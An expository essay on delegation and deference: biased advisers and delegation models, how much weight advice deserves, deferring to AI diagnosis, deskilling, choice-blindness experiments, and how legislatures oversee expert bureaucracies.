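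By the test for capture, she has then let the adviser's goals influence her decisions. If his bias rises by one point, her holding in shares also rises by one point, whereas the holding of a rational client who only asked for advice would not change on average. Her own goals still count, because he adds his eight points to whatever holding is right for her.

She could instead keep the right to decide and follow his recommendations. A rational client finds this hard, because she would want to correct for his bias, and the adviser knows it. A credulous client can do it easily. If all the adviser's clients are credulous, each loses only 0.0064, less than a rational client who tries to correct for his bias.

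Kolotilin and colleagues describe how a principal can also make deference credible by ruling out most options in advance. A university could respond to a department's view of a junior professor in many ways, such as giving a pay rise without tenure, but the usual tenure system allows only tenure or dismissal. The department then has less reason to exaggerate, because the university can no longer make small corrections. In the best such arrangement, the principal always follows the recommendation, and the options she has kept lean towards what the agent wants. When the bias *b* is small, her loss is about 4*b*²/3, so she does nearly as well as she would by delegating.

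### Why a veto can backfire

Dessein found that a client who lets the adviser choose but keeps a veto is typically worse off than one who gives up the veto, unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

Suppose that the client can only accept or refuse the adviser's proposal, and that refusing leaves her with 50% in shares. With *b* = 0.08, one equilibrium looks like this:

| Right share for her | Share she gets with a veto | Share she gets with full delegation |
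|---|---|---|
| Below 42% | Right share plus 8 points | Right share plus 8 points |
| 42% to 58% | 50% | Right share plus 8 points |
| 58% to 74% | 82% | Right share plus 8 points |
| Above 74% | Right share plus 8 points | Right share plus 8 points |

The veto helps her in the second row, where 50% is closer to the right share than his favourite would be, but it hurts her more in the third. If the right share is 62%, the adviser would like to propose 70%, and she would accept if she knew the facts. But he would also propose 70% if the right share were 55%, when she would prefer 50%, so she refuses it. She accepts 82% because he proposes it only when the right share is between 58% and 74%, which makes it no worse for her on average than 50%. The veto raises her expected loss from 0.0064 to 0.0091 and his from zero to 0.0027.

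The fallback causes this problem, and a principal who can choose it does better. Mylovanov (2004), in *Veto-Based Delegation*, proved that a veto with a well-chosen fallback can be at least as good as any other arrangement. In this example the best fallback is 92%. The client accepts any lower proposal, because it is closer to the right share than 92% is, and she refuses anything higher, so the veto only caps the adviser's choice. The client's loss falls to 0.0057, slightly less than under full delegation.

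In *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, Marino (2007) found that a veto beats delegation at any feasible level of conflict if it stops the agent from making low-quality proposals. Advice can also beat delegation if it passes through a third party. In *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, a minister hears from a junior official through a senior one with the opposite bias, whose filtering can make the junior's reports more credible.

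### What the result assumes

In Dessein's model, the client knows her adviser's bias. If she is wrong about it, nothing in the arrangement limits her loss. With an adviser who put all her money into shares regardless of the facts, she would lose 0.333 on average, four times what she would lose by choosing 50% on her own. If one adviser in ten is like this and the others have the expected bias of 0.08, her expected loss from delegating is 0.039, six times what it would be if every adviser had the expected bias. It is also more than she would lose by asking an ordinary biased adviser only for advice and making the decision herself.

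The model also holds the adviser's bias fixed. When the Spanish investment firm set a single trailer fee, its advisers' incentives changed overnight, so a client who had judged her adviser's bias correctly in December could have been wrong about it in January.

Finally, the adviser already has his information when the client hands over the decision. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) studied an adviser who must first put effort into research, and found that the client may prefer one with a small bias to one with none. She can encourage him to do the research by banning the choice he would make without it. If he would pick 58% without research, she can forbid everything close to 58%, so that he has to find out whether to go higher or lower. An adviser who shared her goals would pick 50% without research, and banning 50% would hurt her more, because it is also her own best choice without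 research.

### How much weight an adviser deserves

Most people neither hand over a decision nor ignore the advice. They have an estimate of their own and combine it with the adviser's. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, statistics gives an exact rule for doing this. Let *σ*ₚ² be the variance of the principal's errors and *σ*ₐ² the variance of the adviser's. If she gives his estimate a weight of *w* and her own a weight of 1 − *w*, the variance of the combined error is

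*w*²*σ*ₐ² + (1 − *w*)²*σ*ₚ²

This is smallest when

*w* = *σ*ₚ² / (*σ*ₚ² + *σ*ₐ²)

If the client's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points and the adviser's have a standard deviation of 1, the adviser's estimate gets a weight of 100/101, or about 0.99. Including the client's own estimate barely helps, since it only reduces the standard deviation of the error from 1 to 0.995.

The same weight applies to any bias she has not detected. If his estimates are five points too high, her decisions will be about 4.95 points too high. She is still much better off than she would be alone, so discovering his bias later would not give her a reason to stop listening to him. If their estimates were equally accurate, the same bias would make her decisions only 2.5 points too high.

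A client who suspects a bias but does not know its direction can treat it as extra error. If she thinks that advisers' biases have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of five points, the adviser's error variance rises from 1 to 26. The weight she gives his estimate then falls to 0.79, so about four-fifths of any bias still enters her final estimate.

People often give advice much less weight than they would under the rule. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger found that people favoured their own estimates over an adviser's, and suggested that they did so because they knew their own reasons but not the adviser's. A 2023 meta-analysis by Phoebe Bailey and colleagues put the average weight on advice at about 39%. If our client gave her adviser a weight of 0.39, his five-point bias would shift her estimate by less than two points, but the spread of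 her errors would be about 6 instead of 1.

A retirement client may be less stubborn about taking advice when it matters most, because she is paying for help with a hard problem. Francesca Gino and Don Moore found in *Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice* (2007) that people gave advice too little weight on easy tasks and too much on hard ones. In a 2008 paper, Gino also found that people relied more on advice they had paid for than on free advice of the same quality.

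### A large gap in accuracy

Medicine is now one case where the gap in capability is wide. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* accompanied a paper in *Science* on MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients in steps. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system simulates a panel of clinical experts who decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order, then revise their hypotheses as the results come in.

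Researchers tested Microsoft's AI diagnostic system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It found the expected diagnosis in 83% of them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

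*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced the benchmark, a simulation in which a language model held the case file and released information only when the doctor or the system asked for it. The physicians worked alone, without the specialists they could normally consult, and no patient's treatment depended on the answer. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

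Even so, a doctor who had both her own diagnosis and the system's would usually do well to accept the system's. If the two make mistakes independently, the system is correct in about 90% of the complex cases where exactly one of them is right (0.83 × 0.64 against 0.17 × 0.36), and in about 82% of such emergency cases.

To check the system's reasoning, she would often have to work from a file it had assembled, since it chose the questions and tests. Her errors would then not be independent of its errors. If it never ordered the scan that would have revealed a tumour, both could miss the tumour.

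### Philosophers on deferring to experts

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that it is often irrational to think for oneself, even about important matters. He described a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how others had arrived at particular numbers in it. If each had accepted only what he could check himself, nobody could have known the result. Hardwig held that a layperson can have good reasons to believe a claim without having the evidence for it, as long as she has good reasons to think that an expert has that evidence.

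Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) makes this idea precise. To treat someone as an expert on a question is to adopt their probability as your own. Given that a forecaster's probability of rain is *x*, yours is *x* too. If you know something the forecaster doesn't, you should instead adopt the probability she would have if she knew it as well. When two people disagree, Elga thinks each should ask how likely she would have thought she was to be right, before working through the question but given the circumstances of the disagreement. On this view and the figures above, a doctor who disagrees with MAI-DxO about a complex case should give herself about a one in ten chance of being right, assuming one of them is. She could give herself a higher chance if she had noticed something about the patient that the system couldn't detect.

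Elga's rule concerns what the expert believes, but a client hears only what the adviser says. Even if she is sure that he knows the right share, she must also trust his motives before she has reason to adopt the figure he names.

Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that an authority's belief should replace your own reasons about the question, not just be added to them. She adapts the idea from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, and applies it when you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out yourself. If you then overrule the authority whenever your own reasons seem strong enough, you will tend to do worse, because your reasons are less reliable.

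Under the weighting rule, Zagzebski's proposal amounts to raising the adviser's weight from 0.99 to 1. This barely reduces the client's accuracy. But Jennifer Lackey, in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), objects that someone who sets her own reasons aside has little protection against an authority who abuses her trust. Lackey would treat experts as advisers whose word is strong evidence, to be weighed with the rest of the evidence.

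Zagzebski's condition allows for evidence that an authority is unreliable, such as a bad record, but the person deferring needs some way to get that evidence. A client whose adviser recommends 95% in shares for a nervous 80-year-old has good reason to doubt him, but only if she has her own rough idea of the right figure. Her opinion can deserve only 1% of the weight in the decision and still be most of what she has for judging the adviser. So it seems sensible for her to keep forming opinions, even if she hardly ever acts on them.

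Philosophers have recently asked whether an AI system can be an authority in this sense. In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine argue that accuracy is not enough, because real expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that they think AI systems lack. Rico Hauswald is more open to the idea in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025). He considers the objection that an AI can't testify because it has no beliefs or intentions, and replies that other accounts of authority don't require them.

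For a patient, it probably matters more whether the system's answers are right, and whether they would change if its developer's interests changed, than whether the system understands them. A system could pass both tests without any understanding, and a human specialist who understands a great deal could still give advice that depends on interests other than the patient's.

### Facts and values

All of these arguments assume that there is a right answer and that the adviser is more likely to know it. This assumption is reasonable for a question such as how often share prices have halved over the past century. It is less clearly reasonable when a client is deciding how much risk to take for a richer retirement, because the answer depends on what she cares about.

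An adviser can help a client with her values up to a point. He may have seen hundreds of clients panic in a falling market, and may predict how she would feel better than she can. Her reaction is a fact about her, and she could sensibly defer to him on it. But if she adopts his view that a richer retirement is worth the worry, she has changed her goals. His bias, measured against her new goals, then falls to zero even though his advice hasn't changed.

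Philosophers disagree about whether one should ever defer on moral questions. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills argues that we should aim to understand why an act is right, and that taking someone's word for it doesn't give us that understanding. David Enoch replies in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that if someone else is more likely to be right, refusing to defer exposes other people to a greater risk of being wronged. Enoch's argument is stronger when an adviser helps someone decide how to treat others than when he tells her what she should want.

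A recommendation usually mixes factual judgments with value judgments. "Put 48% in shares" combines a forecast with a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, and the client cannot tell from the figure how much each contributed. The diagnostic system MAI-DxO has a version designed to save money on tests, which scored 81% on the complex cases instead of 83%, according to EconoTimes. Patients and whoever pays for their care should decide whether two more correct diagnoses per hundred cases are worth the added tests. A doctor who follows the system's advice on which tests to order accepts someone's judgment about that tradeoff, perhaps without knowing which version the hospital bought.

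### How sensible deference adds up

A client may be right to defer to her adviser every time and still lose control of her decisions in the long run. Each time, deferring makes sense given how well she could judge the matter herself, but it can leave her less able to judge the next one.

Suppose her adviser has a bias of two points, and she writes down her own estimate before hearing his. She can learn almost nothing about his bias from a single case, because her own errors have a spread of 10 points. She needs about 100 decisions before a two-point average difference is clearly distinguishable from chance (two standard errors). If she gets out of practice and the spread doubles to 20 points, she needs about 400. Yet under the weighting rule she should then trust him even more, since his proper weight has risen from 0.990 to 0.998.

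Even this slow test could easily fail. She will be tempted to stop writing down her estimates, since each gets only 1% of the weight. If she learned everything she knows about investing from the adviser, her estimates will contain his bias, and comparing them with his advice won't reveal it. If his bias grows by half a point a year, comparing this year's advice with last year's won't reveal it either. To detect the drift, she would need a record of what she would have chosen before she met him.

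Other people's judgment may not help a saver who defers to an adviser, because they have the same reasons to defer. If a hundred savers each misjudge the right share independently, with a spread of 10 points, their average error has a spread of only one point. If they all follow an adviser whose estimate is two points too high, their average is also two points too high. Similarly, a patient who asks a second doctor gains little if that doctor consults the same system as the first.

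### Evidence of lost skill

Doctors who use AI may become worse at working without it. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* looked at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot polyps during some colonoscopies but not others. In colonoscopies without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients during the three months before the centres introduced the system and in 22.4% during the three months after.

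Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had not simply failed to learn the skill. But the study, which covered 1,443 patients, was observational, so differences between the patients examined before and after, or in the doctors' workload, could account for some of the fall. Even if the whole effect was real, the doctors were not necessarily wrong to use the AI, since patients examined with it may have been better off.

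People who defer while still learning a skill may never acquire it. *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Those who practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without help. A version that gave hints prepared with teachers largely avoided this harm, so the effect on learning depends on how the adviser helps.

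Research on pilots suggests that some skills fade sooner than others. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gradually took away the automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, but they had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of where they were and recognising failures. Those who had let their attention wander while the automation was flying tended to do worse. A principal who checks an adviser relies mainly on mental skills like these.

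The Polish researchers could detect a decline only because the centres had records from before they adopted AI and the doctors still did some examinations without it. A hospital that used AI for every patient could not have noticed one. Regular examinations without AI would preserve that comparison and give doctors practice, but those patients might get less accurate examinations.

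## Choice blindness and the feeling of having decided

A client who has followed the same adviser for twenty years would probably say that she still makes her own decisions, and she could give a reason for every fund she owns. Psychologists have tested how reliable such answers are by secretly replacing what people chose with something else. Many people don't object, and some explain why they chose the replacement, an effect researchers call choice blindness.

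### The face experiment

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. On some trials, the participant picked it up and explained the choice.

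Each person saw 15 pairs of photographs. In three of these pairs, the experimenter had hidden a second card, showing the other face, behind each photograph. He slid the hidden card across and covered the original with his sleeve, so the participant picked up the face she had just rejected.

The researchers excluded two participants who saw how the trick worked. The others noticed 46 of 354 switches (13%) at the time. Afterwards, an interviewer asked increasingly pointed questions, described the trick and let anyone who claimed to have noticed it pick out the switched faces. Even counting doubtful cases, participants had noticed at most 26% of the switches. Before learning of the trick, those who had noticed nothing heard about a hypothetical experiment just like theirs, and 84% of them said they would have spotted the switch.

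Independent raters found the reasons people gave for switched faces as detailed, emotional and confident as those they gave for faces they had really chosen. Some people must have made up their reasons on the spot, because they mentioned features that only the switched-in face had, such as earrings. Others were clearly still describing the face they had chosen, such as those who praised a woman's smile when the switched-in face looked solemn.

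*Choice Blindness* (Johansson, 2006) describes a computer version of the experiment in which people later saw the pairs again and had to recall their choices. They tended to remember the switched-in picture as the one they had preferred.

### From jam to pensions

The same group repeated the trick in a supermarket. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Hall and colleagues asked 180 shoppers to taste two jams or smell two teas, choose one, then try it again and explain their choice. The jars had a compartment at each end, so the experimenter could switch the contents by turning the jars over. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even with very different pairs, such as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam, they noticed no more than half.

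*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), by Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg, used a questionnaire on a clipboard. As participants turned the page, a patch of glue pulled off a slip of paper, exposing statements with the opposite meaning next to the ratings they had already given. Of 160 participants, 69% accepted at least one of two reversed statements, and many argued for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier.

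Shortly before Sweden's 2010 election, the group altered people's answers to a political survey so that their overall score put them in the opposing camp. Participants noticed at most 22% of the altered answers, and 92% accepted the altered score. When they were asked again how they would vote, up to 48% seemed open to switching between the left and right coalitions, whereas polls had found that 10% or less of voters were. The researchers did not find out how anyone voted.

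Some of these changes last. In two experiments published in 2018, with 140 and 232 participants, Strandberg and colleagues altered people's answers on political issues, and participants corrected only about half of the altered answers. A week later, their opinions were still shifted towards the altered answers, considerably more so among people who also had to argue for them. So an adviser who gets a client to explain a decision the adviser shaped may strengthen her attachment to it.

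The pension experiment in McLaughlin and Somerville's *Choice blindness in financial decision making* (2013) comes closest to our client's situation. In Ireland, 98 people built portfolios of three to six funds from a fictional company's brochure, taking nearly five minutes over each. The experimenters entered each portfolio into a computer, displayed it about five seconds later and asked the participant to explain it. In two of the five rounds, they replaced one of the funds. Participants noticed 24.5% of the swaps when the new fund was similar to the old one and 33.8% when its risk was clearly different. The 33.8% would rise to 50% if everyone who left the experiment because they caught the first swap would also have caught the second.

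For 20% of the 115 swaps people missed, their recorded reasons contradicted their original choice. One person who had picked a fund of American and European bonds praised the "big boom" in Asia. For 62%, people described the fund they had originally picked, although it was no longer on the screen. Most of them apparently still knew what they had wanted and had not checked whether they got it.

### When people notice

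People may notice that their choice has been switched and say nothing. Grassi and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this on a computer, with eight switches in 30 trials. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs and objected to 56% of the switches at the time. Once they knew about the trick, they could pick out 83% of the switches they had not objected to. Ten people had not objected at all, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils also widened at switches they did not report, as pupils do when people are surprised.

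Across both experiments, Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed about two-thirds of the switches they did not report. But in the second experiment, 23 people chose between black-and-white faces, much like those in the original study, and later identified only 29% of the switches they had not reported. They may have noticed more switches and forgotten them, since unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. The objection is therefore strong for colour photographs but weaker for the original result.

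Vogel (2024), in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, reviews how the Lund group that discovered choice blindness replied to the objection that participants were only playing along. Several studies found that people who want to make a good impression, or who tend to comply with requests, are no more prone to the effect than others. Participants' later preferences also changed, which they would have had little reason to do if they were only playing along. Grassi and colleagues answer that some may have knowingly changed their minds because they had no strong preference.

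Trust in the experimenter affects how often people notice a switch. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, showed participants a fake error message partway through the face task, then had an actor come in to fix it. When the actor seemed incompetent, participants caught 44% of the next switches, compared with 11% when he seemed competent and 13% when there had been no error. By the last switch, the groups no longer differed significantly. In two further experiments, remarks in a waiting room and the wording of a welcome message had similar, short-lived effects.

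Johansson and colleagues had predicted that most people would spot the switches if asked to look for them. Vogel and colleagues later tested this online with 200 people. Participants missed 58% of the switches in the usual version and 24% when told to expect them. Suspicion helps a lot, but a client would have to remain suspicious of an adviser she hired because she trusted him.

Another objection is that the options were nearly equal, so people had little reason to care which they got. Johansson and colleagues reply that people missed switches between very different-looking faces just as often. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because two people can look very different and be equally attractive, and the researchers had roughly matched the faces in each pair for attractiveness. In Grassi and colleagues' face experiment, participants reported switches more often when the two faces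 differed more in attractiveness. Vogel's review also lists strong preferences, confidence and familiarity among the factors that help people notice a switch.

The stakes were also low. The Irish experiment did not affect anyone's actual pension, and McLaughlin and Somerville call for studies with real money. Shoppers who were offered their chosen jam or tea as a gift were no more likely to notice a switch. But according to Grassi and colleagues, children choosing between familiar chocolate brands caught about 85% of switches, and people whose answers about their own rule-breaking had been altered caught nearly all of the changes.

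The clients most likely to miss a swap are those who know little about finance, decide quickly and own many funds. In the pension experiment, each extra correct answer on a short test of financial knowledge raised the chance of noticing a swap by about eight percentage points, and each extra minute spent on the portfolio raised it by four. Each extra fund lowered it by six. People who already had a pension were 25 points less likely to notice, perhaps because they were less interested.

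### Inferring one's own part in a decision

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often don't observe the causes of their choices, and may infer them from whatever clues they have. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the right-hand pair almost four times as often as the left-hand one. They praised its quality, and nobody mentioned its position. Because the pairs were identical, this is good evidence that the stated reasons were wrong, but it is weaker evidence that introspection failed, since the effect of position shows up only when many people's choices are compared and no single shopper could have seen it.

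Investment professionals can also misjudge what drives their decisions. Vogel cites a study of 13 stockbrokers in which the importance they said they gave each piece of information correlated at only 0.34 with its actual importance in their judgments. Other studies found people much more accurate. Critics attribute some of the poor results to researchers asking about a whole series of judgments at the end, when people may have forgotten how they made them.

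In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley argued that people feel they caused an action when a matching thought came just before it and they see no other cause. In their experiment, a participant and a confederate moved a cursor together over pictures of small objects. Sometimes the confederate secretly forced the cursor to stop on one, such as a swan. Participants felt more strongly that they had intended the stop if they had heard the word "swan" one or five seconds before it than if they had heard it 30 seconds before or just after. The experiment was small, and sharing the cursor gave people good reason to be unsure who had stopped it. It shows that the feeling of intention can be changed, but it doesn't establish Wegner's occasional suggestion that conscious intentions never cause anything.

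People can also lack the feeling of having decided when they did make the choice. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) had 80 people choose faces by dragging a cursor. In some trials, the computer pushed the cursor to the wrong card but showed the face the person had wanted. Participants rejected it 59% of the time, with high confidence, and were less likely to choose that face later. They seem to have inferred that the face was wrong because the cursor had gone to the wrong place.

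Jay Olson and colleagues produced a related effect in *Simulated thought insertion* (2016). They told 60 people that a brain scanner could read and influence their thoughts, and used a magic trick to make the fake scanner appear to work. When participants believed the scanner was influencing them, they felt less control over which number they picked, and some described an unknown source directing them to the number. A second study found the same. This is fairly direct evidence that beliefs about what caused a choice affect the feeling of control over it, though picking an arbitrary number is a very trivial decision.

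Reports from brain surgery are more dramatic but rest on few patients. José Delgado described in 1969 how stimulating one patient's brain made him turn his head and body as if looking for something. Asked what he was doing, the patient gave answers such as "I am looking for my slippers." Delgado could not tell whether the patient was explaining a movement the current had caused or looking around because the current had caused a hallucination. Wilder Penfield, who stimulated the brains of many patients during operations, reported that they typically said "I didn't do that. You did" when the current made them move.

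In 2009, Michel Desmurget and colleagues electrically stimulated the brains of seven patients. When they stimulated the parietal cortex, patients felt a strong wish to move, and with a stronger current they believed they had moved although their muscles had not. When the researchers stimulated the premotor cortex, patients moved but denied it. So the feeling of having acted and the action can occur separately, at least under electrical stimulation. We can infer little from these cases about how often this happens in ordinary life.

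### What "I decided" is worth

The cursor experiment by Vogel and colleagues also gives a rough measure of how strongly accepting an outcome indicates that the person chose it. When the computer worked normally, people accepted the face they were shown 98.4% of the time. When it secretly swapped the faces, they still accepted 77% of the time. Suppose an observer thinks a swap is as likely as not. If the person accepts the face, the observer should raise the probability that she chose it only from 50% to 56%. An objection is much stronger evidence, raising the probability of a swap from 50% to 93%.

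The exact figures would differ for funds or political opinions, but the asymmetry would probably remain. A client who protests that she never asked for a fund deserves to be taken seriously, but her sincere claim that she chose it is weak evidence of what caused the choice. Testing for capture still requires working out what she would have bought if her adviser's goals had been different.

An adviser can influence a client's choice without a swap by leaving the cheapest fund off the list, and the client has no earlier choice to compare with the result. People who overlook an outright swap will probably also overlook this kind of influence, but choice-blindness experiments do not test this.

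These findings are compatible with people having stable preferences. Vogel's review cites several studies in which people made the same choices again when nobody had interfered, and strong preferences made them more likely to notice a switch. The pension savers who described their original fund still had the preference they started with. But they did not reliably notice when the outcome failed to match it, and someone else could use that failure to change the preference later.

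### Ideas and sentences from an AI

Developers train language models partly on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people make such judgments online. In four trials per person, Wu presented the rejected answer on the next page as their choice and asked them to justify it. The participants did not report 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One person chose a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but when shown the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, praised it as "specific and accurate".

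These raters had little at stake and could no longer see the two answers side by side. About 40% showed some sign of awareness, often only in a questionnaire at the end. This awareness makes little difference to the developer, because a rater who notices and says nothing leaves the same wrong label in the data.

Wu also told fifteen language models that they had picked the answer they had rejected. Nine almost never accepted this while their earlier choice and reasons were still in the conversation. When the earlier message contained only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%, though six models still caught nearly every error. A saver who writes down what she wants, and why, before hearing her adviser would at least have a record to check the result against.

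People lose track of what an AI contributed even when nobody is tricking them. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, asked 184 people to think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then write a sentence about each idea. The participants did each step alone or with a chatbot. A week later, they had to say which ideas and sentences they had produced with the chatbot.

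People remembered an idea's source best when they had both thought of the idea and written the sentence alone. The odds of naming the source correctly were 86% lower when they had thought of the idea themselves but used the chatbot to write the sentence, and 95% lower when they had come up with the idea with the chatbot but written the sentence alone. For example, if someone were right 95% of the time about ideas she had developed entirely alone, her odds would be 19 to 1. Lowering those odds by 95% would leave her right slightly less than half the time. Using the chatbot for both steps caused less confusion than using it for only one, but more than not using it at all.

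Participants also overestimated their accuracy, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. These figures count mistakes in both directions, including crediting the chatbot with one's own ideas, so they do not show that people mostly claim the AI's ideas as their own.

People can feel like the author of a text without knowing it well. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues had people write short essays. Of the 18 who used ChatGPT, 15 could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay shortly afterwards, compared with two of the 18 who wrote without any tools. Yet about half of the ChatGPT users said the essay was entirely theirs. The groups were small, and that answer is not necessarily a mistake, because someone who directs and edits a text has some claim to it.

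In the memory experiment, people did worst when the idea came from the chatbot and they wrote it up themselves. Many people use an adviser in much the same way, taking an option from the adviser and working out the details themselves.

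## Expert agencies and the governments they serve

A government minister's officials collect the facts, draft the options, recommend one, and write the speech explaining her choice. In *Bureaucracy*, the sociologist Max Weber compared the political master of trained officials to a "dilettante facing the expert", whether that master was a king, an elected president, a parliament or the voters.

Weber observed that officials widen the gap by keeping secrets. Diplomats and generals need some secrecy, but he thought officials defended it far beyond that need, because a badly informed parliament is a weak one. An absolute monarch was in some ways worse off than a constitutional king, who could at least learn from public criticism of the officials. Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, and according to Weber his officials simply ignored them. (Landowning nobles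 opposed the decrees too, so the officials may not deserve all the credit.)

Weber thought officials could be indispensable without ruling. He pointed out that slave-owning economies could not do without their slaves, who had no power. He also thought a trained civil service would work for almost anyone who knew how to control it. An occupying army, for example, would need to replace only the top officials, and the rest would carry on as before.

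### A bureau that alone knows its costs

William Niskanen's 1971 model attributes the growth of governments to officials' superior knowledge. In the model, a legislature buys services from a bureau that has no competitors. The head of the bureau wants the largest possible budget and knows both what the services cost and what they are worth to the legislature, while the legislature does not know the costs.

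Suppose *Q* units of the service are worth 100*Q* − *Q*² to the legislature and cost the bureau 20*Q* + *Q*². The best quantity is 20 units, which are worth 1,600 and cost 800, for a gain of 800. The bureau instead offers 40 units for a budget of 2,400, which equals both their cost and their value to the legislature. The legislature therefore neither gains nor loses by agreeing, because the extra 20 units use up the gain of 800.

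If the service is cheaper to produce, the bureau can also waste money. With costs of 20*Q* + 0.2*Q*², it can get a budget of 2,500 for 50 units that cost 1,500, and spend the other 1,000 on staff it does not need. That 1,000 is an agency rent, the amount an agent gains beyond the minimum needed to employ it because the principal cannot fully observe or replace it.

Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, object that Niskanen's legislature behaves irrationally because it tells the bureau the most it would pay for each quantity of a service, then lets the bureau choose. Niskanen's defence was that legislators who want a lot of a service dominate the committee in charge of it, and that the committee gives the full legislature a take-it-or-leave-it budget. But then the committee has the power to set the agenda, and the bureau only benefits from it. Miller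 and Moe add that appropriations committees had a reputation for frugality.

In their own model, the committee makes the decision and the bureau supplies cost information, which may be false. Gill, in *Formal Models of Legislative/Administrative Interaction*, explains that the bureau must now state a cost per unit instead of making an all-or-nothing offer. In the first example above, the bureau gets its largest budget by quoting 50 per unit, at which price the committee buys 25 units for 1,250. The bureau still exaggerates, since its true average cost is 45, but the legislature keeps a gain of 625 that it would have lost in Niskanen's model.

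A bureau may even have a reason to understate its costs. Gill describes a model by Jonathan Bendor, Serge Taylor and Roland Van Gaalen in which legislators can respond to a lower price by buying so much more that the bureau's budget rises. Monitoring and penalties also make a cautious bureau chief less likely to deceive. However, legislators can monitor some things much more easily than others. They can find out what a tank should cost, but they depend on the Defense Department to tell them how much safer one more tank makes the country.

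### Bureaucratic drift

An agency can also influence what a law means in practice. Suppose Congress passes a law to control a pollutant, and the possible standards range from 0 (no limit) to 100 (a complete ban). The president wants 40, Congress wants 60, and they agree on 50. The agency that writes the detailed rules wants 80.

The agency sets the standard at 60. The president wants to bring it back to 50, but that would take a new law, and the legislature won't agree to one because it now has what it wanted. If the agency set the standard at 70, the president and the legislature would both prefer something lower, and they could agree on a new law that left the agency with less than 60. So 60 is the closest the agency can safely get to its own ideal. This is bureaucratic drift, the movement of policy away from what the politicians who enacted it wanted and toward what the agency wants.

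By the test for capture, the agency's goals can move the outcome anywhere between 40 and 60. An agency that wanted no regulation would choose 40, and the legislature would complain. The politicians' goals set the limits of this range, so the agency has more freedom when the politicians disagree more, and none if they both want 50.

In practice, the agency would have more room than this, because passing a law takes time that politicians could spend on something else. If neither bothers unless a law would move the standard at least five points closer to what they want, the agency can set it at almost 65. It can go further if only its own scientists can tell how strict a standard is.

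### Procedures and alarms

Politicians who expect an agency to drift from their wishes have a reason to prevent it while they still agree on what the agency should do. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued in 1987 that much of administrative law serves this purpose. American agencies must usually publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them before the rule takes effect. An agency therefore cannot surprise politicians with a finished policy that already has supporters.

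Procedures can also favour the groups that the law was meant to help, which political scientists call stacking the deck. For example, a law can require a drug company to prove that a new drug is safe, or require the regulator to prove that a chemical is dangerous. The same regulator, with the same evidence, will approve more products under the second rule, so politicians can influence its decisions through their choice of rule without understanding the chemistry.

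The evidence for deck-stacking is mixed. Balla (1998), in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, examined comments on a reform of the fees that Medicare, the US health programme for older people, pays doctors. The agency responded more to doctors who expected their fees to fall than to those the reform was meant to benefit. Balla notes that Congress may still have influenced the agency in other ways.

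Once an agency is at work, legislators need to learn what it is doing. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguish "police patrols", in which legislators look for problems through audits and hearings, from "fire alarms", in which they make it easy for citizens and interest groups to complain. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions a year and ten of them depart from what Congress wanted. A committee that examines 50 at random each year will find, on average, one such decision every two years. A fire alarm requires almost no work from the committee, and the people a decision harms will often notice it immediately.

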